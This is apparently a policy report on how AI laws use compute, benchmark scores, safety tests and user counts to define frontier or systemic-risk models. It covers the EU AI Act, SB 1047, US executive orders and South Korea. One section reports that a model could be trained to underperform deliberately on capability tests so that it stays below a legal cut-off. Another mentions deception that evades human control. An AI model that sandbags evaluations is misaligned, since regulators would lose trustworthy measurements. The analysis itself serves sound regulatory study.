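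The idea comes from *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024). They analyzed 77 models and interpreted the first component as general capability because it was a weighted average of all their benchmarks. Hobbhahn and colleagues adopt that interpretation. Their formula takes scores written as fractions and multiplies each by a weight: 3.27 for GPQA-diamond, 2.60 for MMLU-Pro, 2.30 for MATH-level-5 and 1.98 for HumanEval. It then adds up the four results and subtracts 5.25.

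The four tests contribute almost equally to the component, with shares between 23 and 26 percent. The weights in the formula differ more because each is divided by its test's spread. Scores on GPQA-diamond lie closest together, so a single point there counts the most. The formula subtracts 5.25 so that a model with average scores gets a total of about zero. A model that got everything wrong would score −5.25, and a perfect one 4.90.

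### GPT-4o as the cut-off

The regulator would choose the reference model on legal, policy and risk grounds. Hobbhahn and colleagues use OpenAI's GPT-4o only as an example, and add that by July 2025 OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 would have been more realistic. The table applies the formula to GPT-4o and to Mistral Large 2411, the next model down.

| Benchmark | Weight | GPT-4o: score | GPT-4o: score × weight | Mistral Large: score | Mistral Large: score × weight |
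|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 2.60 | 0.735 | 1.9110 | 0.697 | 1.8122 |
| GPQA-diamond | 3.27 | 0.439 | 1.4355 | 0.419 | 1.3701 |
| MATH-level-5 | 2.30 | 0.476 | 1.0948 | 0.556 | 1.2788 |
| HumanEval | 1.98 | 0.902 | 1.7860 | 0.866 | 1.7147 |
| Total after subtracting 5.25 | | | 0.977 | | 0.926 |
| Total in the study | | | 0.993 | | 0.942 |

Mistral Large falls outside the class. The totals differ slightly from those in the study because the published weights are rounded, which would be harmless in a research paper but not in a regulation. If the law set the cut-off at 0.993, GPT-4o's score in the study, and required companies to use the rounded formula, GPT-4o would fall below the cut-off.

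The two models differ by about 0.051 on either calculation. Each percentage point on GPQA-diamond adds 0.0327, so Mistral Large would close the gap by scoring 1.6 points higher there, 43.5 percent instead of 41.9. With those few extra correct answers, Mistral would have a model classified as posing systemic risk.

The result also depends on the weight given to each test. As a simpler alternative, Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest scaling every test from 0 to 1 and averaging the results, with weights taken from either the principal component or the regulator's view of each test's importance. With equal weights, GPT-4o averages 0.638 and Mistral Large 0.635. Doubling the weight of MATH-level-5 puts Mistral Large ahead, 0.619 to 0.606. The order already reverses when MATH-level-5's share of the total weight rises from 25 percent to just over 28 percent.

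Other rankings are also sensitive to weights. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) examined a public leaderboard of 4,576 models and six benchmarks, and found that the top model changed 38 percent of the time under random weights. Principal-component weights have the advantage that nobody can choose them with a particular company in mind. But they reflect how the models in the table happen to differ, which may have nothing to do with how much mathematics matters to public safety.

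Changing the reference model has a larger effect than changing the benchmark weights. Nine of the 33 models reach GPT-4o's score, including GPT-4o itself. Doubling the weight of MATH-level-5 in the simple average adds one model to the nine, whereas using o1-preview as the reference would leave only o1-preview and o3-mini. A regulator that wanted fewer borderline disputes could pick a reference model with a wide gap below it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, scores 0.442 higher than the next model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, which is almost nine times GPT-4o's lead over Mistral Large. However, new models may soon fill such a gap.

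### The three-step screen

Running every benchmark on an obviously weak model would waste money. Hobbhahn and colleagues therefore propose a screen, with pass marks that they describe as illustrative:

1. A model that scores below 65 percent on MMLU-Pro drops out.
2. The remaining models take GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5. A model drops out if it scores "lower than 40% and 45% respectively".
3. The models still left take the other benchmarks, and the formula decides.

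On the scores in the table, 19 of the 33 models drop out at step 1. Eleven of the other 14 reach both marks in step 2, and Llama 3.1 70B misses both. The outcome for the remaining two depends on the meaning of "and". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B scored 35.9 percent on GPQA-diamond, below the mark, and 45.2 percent on MATH-level-5, just above that test's mark. Claude 3 Opus reached the first mark and missed the second, with 44.4 and 37.7 percent. Both models go on to step 3 if a model has to miss both marks to drop out, but not if one miss is enough. "Respectively" doesn't settle the question, since it only matches each percentage to its test.

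The rest of the study supports either reading. Its executive summary describes the screen as excluding models that "perform poorly on individual benchmarks", which suggests that missing one threshold is enough to exclude a model. Yet Hobbhahn and colleagues justify the screen as a way to avoid testing models that are clearly not capable enough, and missing the threshold on one of two hard tests by a few points doesn't clearly show that a model is incapable.

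With GPT-4o as the reference, the ambiguity doesn't affect these two models' final classification, because their totals of 0.523 and 0.493 are well below the cut-off. But it could affect the classification of a more specialized model. A hypothetical model that scores 75 percent on MMLU-Pro, 39 on GPQA-diamond, 90 on MATH-level-5 and 95 on HumanEval would have a total of 1.93, higher than DeepSeek-V3's. On one reading it would belong in the class, but on the other it would be excluded before the total is calculated. Writing "either" or "both" would remove the ambiguity.

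The pass marks also have to suit the reference model. GPT-4o-mini fails step 1 with 63.2 percent on MMLU-Pro, while Amazon's Nova Pro passes the first two steps, even though GPT-4o-mini has the higher total score (0.798 against 0.739). If the regulator made Nova Pro the reference without changing the pass marks, GPT-4o-mini would avoid classification despite exceeding the reference model's total.

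### Test settings and a failed run

A common cut-off makes sense only if everybody runs the tests the same way. For the four question-and-answer benchmarks, Hobbhahn and colleagues specify prompts without worked examples and let the model write out its reasoning before it answers. They set the temperature, which controls the randomness of the output, to 1. Testers run MMLU-Pro once and average three runs of each of the others. For the agentic tests, the model gets a command line and tools for running Python code and editing files. These settings are deliberately ordinary because the aim is to compare models rather than to find each model's best possible performance. The regulator could also publish ready-made code in Inspect, an open-source testing framework.

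The list sets no limit on how much text a model may generate, and such a limit spoiled one of the study's own results. DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length, kept running out of tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) before it submitted an answer. It scored 7.1 percent on GPQA-diamond and −2.658 overall, ranking 31st of 33 models, behind the much older Llama 2 7B. Hobbhahn and colleagues acknowledge that the test failed and that other models may have had similar problems. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) applied the same statistical technique to a similar set of benchmarks, and there DeepSeek-R1 tied for first with o1-preview among 19 models.

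DeepSeek-R1 scored 49.9 percent on MMLU-Pro, so the screen would have excluded it at step 1, and its developer would have had no duty to assess it further.

A failed run also changes the formula for every other model. DeepSeek-R1 and three other models scored below 23 percent on HumanEval. Without these four, the standard deviation on that test falls from about 23 points to about 10, so each point would count for more than twice as much if nothing else changed. The table also gives Llama 2 7B 73.3 percent on MATH-level-5, slightly more than o1-preview, which is hard to believe. Hobbhahn and colleagues estimated a small number of missing values statistically, and an estimate or a faulty run is a likelier explanation for this score than real ability. They describe the table as a proof of concept and say that a real version would have to be much more rigorous.

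### What one number leaves out

The first principal component explains 69 percent of the variance in the standardized scores, the second 18 percent and the third 6 percent. To support their method, Hobbhahn and colleagues cite Ruan and colleagues, who found that three components explain about 97 percent. But the formula Hobbhahn and colleagues propose uses only the first component, so it ignores 31 percent of the variation between models.

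This share depends on which models and tests are in the table. Ruan and colleagues put the first component's share at nearly 80 percent. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, which uses more benchmarks, puts it at about half. Krakauer found that it fell from 92 percent for models from 2023 and early 2024 to 64 percent once reasoning models arrived, though the later group contained only four models.

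The first component misses differences between models that may matter to a regulator. Epoch AI found a second, weaker component that distinguishes models good at agentic tasks but worse at vision and advanced mathematics, a profile typical of Anthropic's Claude models. It suggests two reasons why the first component dominates. A single underlying ability may drive performance on all tasks, or developers may be working on many separate abilities at once because customers want them all. If the second explanation is right, a developer could build a model that leads in one dangerous field and is mediocre elsewhere, and a weighted sum of its scores might place it outside the class.

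Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the first component is largely a proxy for model size, and that components of this kind fit the chosen benchmarks too closely to predict results on new ones well. His method, which separates size from capability, predicted results better on tests that were not used to fit it. If he is right, the formula partly reintroduces the measure of scale that Article 51(1)(a) was supposed to supplement. The case for the formula is that it would still catch models that do well with little compute, which a compute threshold would miss. Ruan and colleagues found that the first component rises with training compute within each family of models, but that families differ in how much capability they get from the same compute.

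### What the robustness tests show

Hobbhahn and colleagues tested how much their ranking changed when they added random errors to the scores, removed benchmarks or removed models. They measured the change with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings agree on the order of every pair of models and −1 if they disagree on every pair. The 33 models form 528 pairs.

| Change | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
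| Random errors with a standard deviation of 2.5 points | 0.966 |
| Random errors with a standard deviation of 5 points | 0.913 |
| One benchmark removed | 0.913 to 0.932 |
| Two benchmarks removed | 0.799 to 0.883 |
| One model removed (average of 100 trials) | 0.999 |
| 30 models removed (average of 100 trials) | 0.813 |

These values are high. Even with errors of 2.5 points, only about nine of the 528 pairs change order. Hobbhahn and colleagues conclude that the method is robust enough for all practical purposes, though they call the analysis preliminary.

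A measure that averages over all pairs can hide whether a particular model crosses the cut-off, though, which is what matters for a legal threshold. Independent errors of 2.5 points in each of the four scores produce an error in a model's total with a standard deviation of about 0.13, compared with the gap of 0.051 between Mistral Large and GPT-4o. With the cut-off fixed at 0.993, Mistral Large would cross it about one time in three. Hobbhahn and colleagues consider errors of this size unusually large, but with errors half as large, Mistral Large would still cross about one time in five. Gemini 1.5 Flash would almost never exceed a cut-off set at Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score.

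Independent random errors are a mild test because they partly cancel out across the four scores, whereas a distortion running through all of one company's results would not. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 4,000 models on a public leaderboard and found that information about who contributed a model explained about 9 percent of the variance relevant to rankings, more than its architecture or type of deployment did. Some of this variance may come from differences in how contributors train their models rather than from error, and adding random noise cannot show how much.

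The tests also cannot show that the original ranking was correct. Removing other models at random does not correct DeepSeek-R1's scores, so a high tau may only mean that the same mistake recurs each time. Such statistics cannot show that models above GPT-4o pose systemic risk and models below it do not.

### Deliberate underperformance and conflicting results

Companies usually want high benchmark scores, but a provider close to the cut-off has a reason to want low ones. Hobbhahn and colleagues consider two ways a provider could get them. It could train its model to do worse on the tests, or it could put little effort into testing the model.

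They would counter the first by forbidding training on the test questions, whether to raise or lower scores, and relying on statistical analysis and whistleblowers to detect violations. They also expect reputation to deter companies, since customers may take a low score as a sign of a poor product. This deters large drops but not small ones. Qwen2.5-72B, the model just above GPT-4o, would fall below the cut-off if it lost 3.6 points on GPQA-diamond, and few customers would notice. The screen could make evasion even easier, because if missing one mark in step 2 is enough, a provider needs to lower only one score.

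The prescribed settings guard against careless testing on question-and-answer benchmarks by leaving the tester few choices. Agentic tests are harder to police because the tester decides more about how the model carries out the task.

Hobbhahn and colleagues add a rule for conflicting results. If the regulator gets substantially better performance from a model with the same methods the provider claims to have used, the regulator's result takes precedence. A lower result from the regulator would not help a provider whose own score was above the cut-off. This suits a test of capability, because a low score is weaker evidence than a high one.

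The same-methods condition protects providers from a regulator with more time and cleverer prompts, but it also prevents the rule from correcting errors caused by the prescribed settings. If DeepSeek had reported the study's faulty result and the regulator repeated the test with the same token limit, DeepSeek-R1 would run out of tokens again. If the regulator raised the limit, it would be using a different method, and the rule would no longer apply. The regulator would first have to change the prescribed settings and then request a new test.

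"Substantially better" is also vague. An improvement of two points on GPQA-diamond is small, but it would be enough to bring Mistral Large into the class. A model's answers also vary from run to run at temperature 1, so a regulator that repeated a test often enough could eventually get a higher score from an unchanged model. Fixing the number of runs in advance for both sides would prevent this. The regulator could then define a substantial difference as one larger than the normal variation between runs.

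### The six-monthly update

Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend reviewing the benchmarks, the thresholds, the set of covered models and the test instructions every six months. Harder benchmarks would replace saturated ones in the basket. The cut-off would rise as models improve, and some older models would fall out of the class.

The new cut-off would fall between the least capable of the "most advanced" models and the most capable of the rest. The regulator must already have decided which models are the most advanced, because the formula only ranks models and applies that decision consistently to new ones. *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), the companion study on the wider category of general-purpose models, also does not set a numerical threshold. It finds that the choice of average and cut-off affects which models qualify.

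If a regulator replaces a benchmark, it has to test the reference model and the other models in the table on the new one, then recalculate the formula's averages, spreads, weights and constant. A score of 0.993 under the old version could not be compared with scores under the new one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, describes a method that uses models' overlapping results to place different benchmarks, and the models tested on them, on a single scale. A regulator could use it to compare an old model with a new one even if they had taken different tests.

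The proposal has no transitional rule for a model still in development when an update takes effect. A provider that contests the compute presumption before training might forecast results on benchmarks that the regulator drops before the model is finished.

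## How several criteria combine in one definition

A definition that uses several criteria has to state how they combine. A formula can add up four benchmark scores because all four measure capability, but compute, training cost and number of users have no common unit. Drafters have four main options for combining such criteria: treat any one as enough, require all of them, let one create a presumption that other evidence may overturn, or have an official weigh them all and decide.

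Suppose a law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the legislature then adds a benchmark score as a second criterion. This can only widen the law's coverage if meeting either criterion is enough, and can only narrow it if the law requires both. The choice also determines which developers can know in advance whether the law applies, since an operation count is easier to predict than a benchmark result. If either criterion is enough, a developer whose model exceeds 10^26 operations knows that the law applies, but one below that threshold can't be sure until the model is tested. If the law requires both, a developer below the threshold knows that its model is exempt whatever it scores, while one above it has to wait for the test.

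| How the criteria combine | Effect of adding a criterion | What a clear compute figure settles | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one is enough | Same coverage or wider | Models above it are in | SB 1047, May 2024 version |
| All are necessary | Same coverage or narrower | Models below it are out | SB 1047, final version |
| One creates a presumption | Depends on how hard rebuttal is | Who has to prove the case | AI Act, Article 51(2) |
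| An official weighs them | Hard to predict | Nothing by itself | AI Act, Annex XIII |

*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, describes the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP as sufficient but not necessary for classification. This slightly overstates the threshold's effect, because a provider can try to rebut the presumption. Under Annex XIII, the Commission weighs several criteria, which lets it deal with cases that nobody foresaw. However, a provider can know its own figure on every criterion and still be unable to work out the result.

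### California's SB 1047, before and after

Before SB 1047 was vetoed, the legislature changed the bill's definition of a covered model from criteria joined by "or" to criteria joined by "and". The version that the state Senate passed in May 2024 covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or with enough computing power that it "could reasonably be expected" to perform at least as well as a model trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024. Performance would be measured on the benchmarks "commonly used" to assess the general performance of leading models. The drafters wanted the second criterion to keep the bill effective once better algorithms made small training runs more productive.

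Critics argued that the bill would stifle innovation, and the State Assembly amended it repeatedly. The final version covered a model if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million, which the developer would calculate from average cloud prices at the start of training. It had no alternative test based on benchmarks. A fine-tuned version of a covered model counted separately if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

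Three invented models show the difference. The last column adds SB 53, which uses compute alone.

| Invented model | SB 1047, May 2024 | SB 1047, final | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oak: 2 × 10^26 operations, $180 million | In | In | In |
| Pine: 4 × 10^25 operations, $30 million, expected to match a 10^26 model from 2024 | In | Out | Out |
| Rowan: 3 × 10^26 operations, $70 million, trained after prices fall | In | Out | In |

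In 2024 the cost condition excluded no models, since a training run of more than 10^26 operations already cost more than $100 million. It would have started to matter as computing got cheaper. If 10^26 operations cost exactly $100 million, halving the price of computing would raise the effective threshold to 2 × 10^26, and a tenfold fall would raise it to 10^27. Better algorithms would also make models below that rising threshold more capable. The final version therefore protected smaller developers from rules meant for richer companies, but it would have missed a growing number of capable models.

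The May version had the opposite tendency. More models would have met its benchmark standard every year, because it stayed fixed at 2024 performance, whereas the AI Act compares a model with the most advanced models at the time. A developer would also have had to compare its model with one that nobody had yet built, since the most capable models of the time had used 5 × 10^25 operations or fewer, according to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*.

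The benchmark clause in the May version was based on the performance one could reasonably expect from a given amount of computing power, rather than on test results. A developer could estimate that performance before training, which made the clause usable early. But the clause also covered a model whose training run went badly, even if the model scored poorly.

### Two definitions for one term in Executive Order 14110

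In its main definition of a "dual-use foundation model", President Biden's Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), required a model to meet several conditions together. The model had to be trained on broad data, generally use self-supervision (learning from raw data without human labels), have at least tens of billions of parameters and work in a wide range of contexts. It also had to show, or be easy to modify to show, "high levels of performance" at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health.

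For this last condition, the order gave three examples: making it substantially easier for non-experts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. Any one of these was enough, and because the list began with "such as", a comparable danger could also count. The definition applied even to models with safeguards meant to stop users from reaching the dangerous capabilities.

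The order's second definition was to apply to its reporting duties until the Department of Commerce wrote its own technical conditions. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences.

Each definition covered some models that the other did not. A DNA model with 7 billion parameters, trained with 2 × 10^23 operations, would have met the placeholder but failed the main definition, because it was too small and its data were too narrow. A general model with 70 billion parameters, trained with 5 × 10^25 operations and easily modified to help a novice make a pathogen, would have met the main definition but fallen below the placeholder's threshold, so its developer would not have had to file a report under the placeholder.

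Using the same term for both categories invites confusion, but having both was practical because the main definition showed Commerce what the rules were for, and the placeholder gave companies a number they could check immediately. Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security* notes that President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### A classified threshold for voluntary reviews

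Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), relies on test results alone and gives no compute figure. It orders several departments to develop a classified benchmarking process for advanced cyber capabilities and to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes that determination after consulting other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the head of the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA.

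"Such a determination" most naturally means the choice of threshold. If so, the Director sets a score, and a model's benchmark results determine whether it meets the designation. But the order also lets developers ask the government whether a model under development meets the designation, which could mean that officials judge models one by one. On either reading, cyber capability is the only criterion in the text, so the designation would not cover a model that could help somebody culture a virus but was poor at hacking.

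The designation creates no legal duty. Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before its planned release to other trusted partners, and the order bars using this section as authority for a mandatory license. An error in the threshold therefore has smaller consequences for a company than an error under the AI Act would.

In *President Trump Issues Executive Order on Advanced AI Review*, lawyers at Steptoe expected the term to cover highly capable general-purpose or dual-use systems and to exclude routine business models, but this was a guess because the order doesn't state the boundary. The White House completed the framework by early August and kept it confidential. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that OpenAI submitted its Astra model for review, though neither companies nor officials have to disclose results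 or even participation. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* relays a Politico report in which sources said the vetting would cover only top-tier products from American developers and exempt cheaper ones. If so, officials have added two conditions, nationality and market tier, that are not in the order's definition.

De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that governments may review such models before release but wants a public screen based on compute or capability alongside the classified tests. She points to export controls, where the government has long published limits such as encryption key lengths while keeping its assessment methods secret. With a public screen, most developers would know that they can ignore the process. But if officials tested only the models that passed the screen, a model would have to meet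 both criteria to be covered, and a compute screen would miss a model trained with little compute that had exceptional hacking skills. A capability screen would catch that model if results on the public tests matched those on the classified ones reasonably well.

### South Korea's additional conditions

South Korea's AI Basic Act imposes safety duties on developers of what its regulators call high-performance AI. The details are in its Enforcement Decree, and accounts of the decree differ on whether compute is the only criterion. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), citing a legislative notice from the science ministry, gives a single criterion of at least 10^26 operations. The Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act*, which discusses the September 2025 draft, gives the same one.

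By contrast, ZwillGen's *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* states that a model must meet "all the following criteria", which begin with 10^26 operations and state-of-the-art technology. The International Trade Administration, part of the US Department of Commerce, lists compute, state-of-the-art technology and a potentially broad impact on fundamental rights, but doesn't say whether meeting one is enough. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* places the "additional risk-based criteria" in a separate draft notice on safety. This may explain the disagreement, since a reader who looked only at the draft decree could easily have missed them.

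South Korea most likely requires compute and the other criteria together, although only ZwillGen says so plainly. On this reading, a developer below 10^26 operations is certainly not covered, as in California. A developer above that figure can still argue that its model is no longer state of the art or has little effect on fundamental rights, which it could not do under SB 53. The state-of-the-art condition would also let old models leave the class without a change to the compute figure.

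The decree's threshold is a total number of operations, as shown by the word "cumulative", which Cooley and ZwillGen both use. ZwillGen and the Stimson Center describe the threshold in operations per second, which would make it a measure of speed, but reaching 10^26 operations per second would take a hundred billion chips that each perform 10^15.

How the criteria combine matters to few developers so far. Asia Business Daily reported that no Korean or foreign model met the compute standard in the draft decree, and the Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* predicted that it would apply to only a very limited set of models. Companies seldom publish their operation counts, so outsiders can't easily check either claim.

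### How errors combine

Combining criteria also changes how often a definition misclassifies models. For example, three tests for a dangerous capability might each wrongly flag 10 percent of the models that lack it (false positives) and miss 20 percent of those that have it (false negatives). This example assumes for now that the tests are independent, meaning that an error on one doesn't change the chance of an error on another.

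If a legal definition uses three independent tests, each of which wrongly flags 10 percent of harmless models and misses 20 percent of dangerous ones, its error rates depend on how many positive results it requires. When one is enough to cover a model, the definition excludes a harmless model only if all three tests are negative. The chance of that is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 72.9 percent, so the definition wrongly covers 27.1 percent of harmless models. It misses a dangerous model only if all three tests miss it, and the chance of that is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 percent. When the definition requires three positive results, it wrongly covers only 0.1 percent of harmless models but misses 48.8 percent of dangerous ones, because a single negative result excludes a model.

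Requiring two of three tests gives 2.8 percent false positives and 10.4 percent false negatives. Both rates are lower than for a single test, and neither of the other rules lowers both.

The practical effect of these rates depends on how many models are dangerous. If 10 of 100 models are dangerous, an "any one" rule would cover nearly all 10 and about 24 harmless ones. An "all three" rule would cover about five dangerous models and almost no harmless ones. A "two of three" rule would cover about nine dangerous models and two or three harmless ones. A legislature could reasonably accept 24 misclassified models if classification only leads to further testing, but reject that many if it leads to a ban on release.

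Real tests are rarely independent. Suppose the three tests act as a single test half the time and independently the other half. Their errors then have a correlation of 0.5.

| Rule | False positives, independent | False negatives, independent | False positives, correlated | False negatives, correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single test | 10% | 20% | 10% | 20% |
| Any one of three | 27.1% | 0.8% | 18.6% | 10.4% |
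| Two of three | 2.8% | 10.4% | 6.4% | 15.2% |
| All three | 0.1% | 48.8% | 5.1% | 34.4% |

When the tests' errors are correlated, every rule performs more like a single test. If the errors were perfectly correlated, the three tests would always agree, and the choice between "or" and "and" would make no difference. Correlation is most worrying for the "any one" rule, whose main attraction is its low false negative rate, which here rises from 0.8 to 10.4 percent.

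When a definition combines several tests, the relevant correlation is between their errors about the same model. The high correlations between benchmark scores that Epoch AI found don't measure this directly, because scores also correlate when strong models correctly do well on most tests. A token limit that cuts off a model's answers can distort several tests at once, as can a tester who counts refusals as inability. A provider can also lower all its model's scores together by training it to underperform. To get the benefit of three tests, a regulator would need different methods and preferably different testers, since three question sets run on the same harness may be little better than one test.

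The choice of rule also affects how easily a provider can deliberately evade the law. If the law requires all three results, a provider can avoid being covered by failing one test. Under a "two of three" rule it has to fail two tests, and under an "any one" rule it has to fail all three.

### Adding safety benchmarks to capability

A highly capable model may pose little danger, while a mediocre one may be unusually willing or able to help with a particular kind of attack. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) proposes supplementing capability scores with safety benchmarks, which test for harmful outputs and behavior. The study, from the same Joint Research Centre series as the benchmark formula, covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and other mass-casualty weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control.

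Vanschoren calls his proposal a "dual-trigger" framework, which suggests that either trigger is enough. Much of his argument supports that reading, since he wants safety benchmarks to identify dangerous models regardless of their general intelligence. But his final recommendation would classify models on "a combination" of high-impact capabilities and demonstrated harmful propensities, which could mean that a model needs both. Requiring both would exclude capable models that behave well, whereas accepting either would include dangerous models that score poorly on capability tests.

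To save money, Vanschoren would first give all general-purpose models cheap capability tests and quick checks for manipulation and loss of control. A model that scored below a minimum and showed no warning signs would generally skip the expensive safety tests, unless it was designed for or deployed in a sensitive field. Vanschoren cites models with modest general scores but exceptional skill at planning cyberattacks as a reason for safety benchmarks. Yet such a model could skip the expensive tests, because the quick checks don't cover cyberattacks. Setting the minimum well below the frontier or adding a short cyber test would reduce the problem.

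Safety benchmarks also measure something different from capability. AI Luminate, a set of tests covering 12 kinds of hazard, measures how well a model resists prompts meant to draw out dangerous or illegal answers. A developer can improve that result by training the model to refuse, even though the model keeps the underlying knowledge. Executive Order 14110 disregarded such safeguards, and the Commission rejects them as a ground for leaving the systemic-risk class. Letting a model leave the class because of a good safety score would contradict both positions, but using safety scores only to add models that score badly would not.

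The tests may not yet be good enough for either role. Vanschoren cites a survey of 144 safety evaluations and warns that many cover only narrow subjects or use questions written by AI models, which can be unreliable. He considers cybersecurity testing fairly mature, but tests for manipulation and loss of control are at an early stage. Many models fail more than 10 percent of AI Luminate's prompts, so a strict pass mark could classify a large part of the market. He recommends funding, common protocols and an expert group to review the benchmarks before the law relies heavily on them.

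### Adding the number of users

Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, give a different reason to look beyond capability. They worry about biased models that shape what people read and believe. A chatbot that tends to argue against AI regulation has little effect with a thousand users, but with tens of millions it might influence public opinion, even if it isn't near the frontier. They accept that wide use alone is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but they think harms of this kind are almost certainly happening already.

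Röttger and colleagues define reach as the number of people who interact with a model directly. Reading an article that a model wrote doesn't count, because otherwise every major model would reach almost every internet user. Companies that offer a model through a chat interface or a programming interface would report each month how many users send it more than N requests, and the regulator would add up the figures for each model. They expect a company's duty to report to begin at thousands of users, but think reach might affect a model's classification only when it has millions. Since nobody knows how users are distributed, they suggest collecting reports for several months before setting the thresholds.

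A model's monthly users in the EU are hard to count. A firm with one API account may serve two million people through its own app, so the regulator needs that firm's figures too. A person who uses a model through several services may also be counted more than once, although Röttger and colleagues expect the overall effect to be small. They reject downloads and online popularity as substitutes because these don't show how many people in the EU used a model in a given month. Surveys wouldn't work because most people don't know which version of a model they are using. The study leaves open whether the AI Act allows the Commission to demand the monthly reports.

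The legal basis for classifying a model by reach alone is also uncertain. Recital 111 refers to high-impact capabilities "or" a significant impact on the market due to reach, which supports treating reach as an alternative. However, Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. A provider of a popular model with unremarkable capabilities could argue that biased answers are not specific to high-impact capabilities, since much weaker models give them too. Röttger and colleagues consider using reach legally feasible, but present it as one criterion among several, which is the safer position.

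Their own objections concern policy more than law. A reach criterion would put duties on more companies and might distract from the dangers of frontier models. Bias is politically contentious, and the regulator would need experts in social effects as well as in weapons and hacking. Some of the resulting duties, such as protecting a model's weights from theft, would also do little about political bias, although a provider could assess bias in the same risk report that covers cyberattacks.

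### Do more criteria mean more disputes?

Every additional criterion gives lawyers something new to contest. They can argue about whether an answer on a safety benchmark was harmful, or about how many requests make someone a user if the definition includes a user count. The argument about users would closely resemble the one over visitor counts under the Digital Services Act.

The number of serious disputes depends on how the law combines the criteria. If all are necessary, a provider can escape by defeating only the weakest finding. If any one is enough, the provider has to defeat every ground the regulator relies on, so a provider far above a compute threshold gains nothing by disputing its user count. Adding alternative criteria therefore causes disputes mainly over models that no clear criterion already covers. A decision that weighs the criteria together is the most open to challenge,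 because a small change in any of them might have changed the result and the provider can't tell which one was decisive.

A legislature could give the less reliable criteria a smaller role. A poor safety score or a few million users could oblige a provider to submit its model for a fuller evaluation without placing it in the class. Providers would still dispute the user count, but those that lost would face a round of testing instead of the full set of duties.

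## Why one model gets different results under different evaluation methods

A single model can get different results for the same capability because testers choose the software around the model, the rule for marking its answers and the success rate they require. Any of these choices can change whether the same model crosses a legal threshold, and the laws and bills described so far do not specify most of these choices.

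### The harness

ARC-AGI-3 is ARC Prize's benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. People can solve every game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7 percent with one harness and 99.9 percent with another.

The Standard harness gives every company's model the same plain interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize ran Astra with both harnesses at six levels of "reasoning effort", a setting for how much the model reasons before it acts.

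| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Reasoning effort greatly affects scores with the Standard harness but hardly affects them with the Provider Adapter. Even with the Standard harness, Astra did better with no reasoning than with a little. The run that scored 99.9 percent cost $18,817, compared with $26,098 for the best Standard run, so a cap on testing costs that allowed the best Standard run would also have allowed this one.

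If a law covered every model that scored at least 80 percent on ARC-AGI-3, Astra would be covered under one harness but not the other, even though both scores are valid. According to ARC Prize, the Standard harness shows how models from different companies compare under equal conditions, while the Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. The legal dispute would be about which score the threshold refers to. The AI Act's phrase "match or exceed" describes a comparison, so the Standard harness suits it better. The Provider Adapter better suits a provision on what a model could help an attacker do, at least if the attacker can pay for access to the same features.

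Comparing scores from different harnesses is worse than using either harness throughout, and it is easy to do by accident. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how Astra's score of 99.9 percent spread alongside a score of 7.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI flagship, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. TNW had made the same comparison in its own launch coverage. A regulator that relied on published scores to establish the "recorded" capabilities of the leading models could repeat the error. A new model that scored 75 percent on the Standard harness would beat Astra on that harness, but it would look far behind if the regulator had recorded Astra's score as 99.9 percent.

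OpenAI complained about the official harness in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard got past the first level. With OpenAI's own harness, Sol solved all six levels. A provider close to a legal cut-off would have had a reason to accept the official harness, because a lower score could keep its model under the cut-off.

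### Marking a model that cheats

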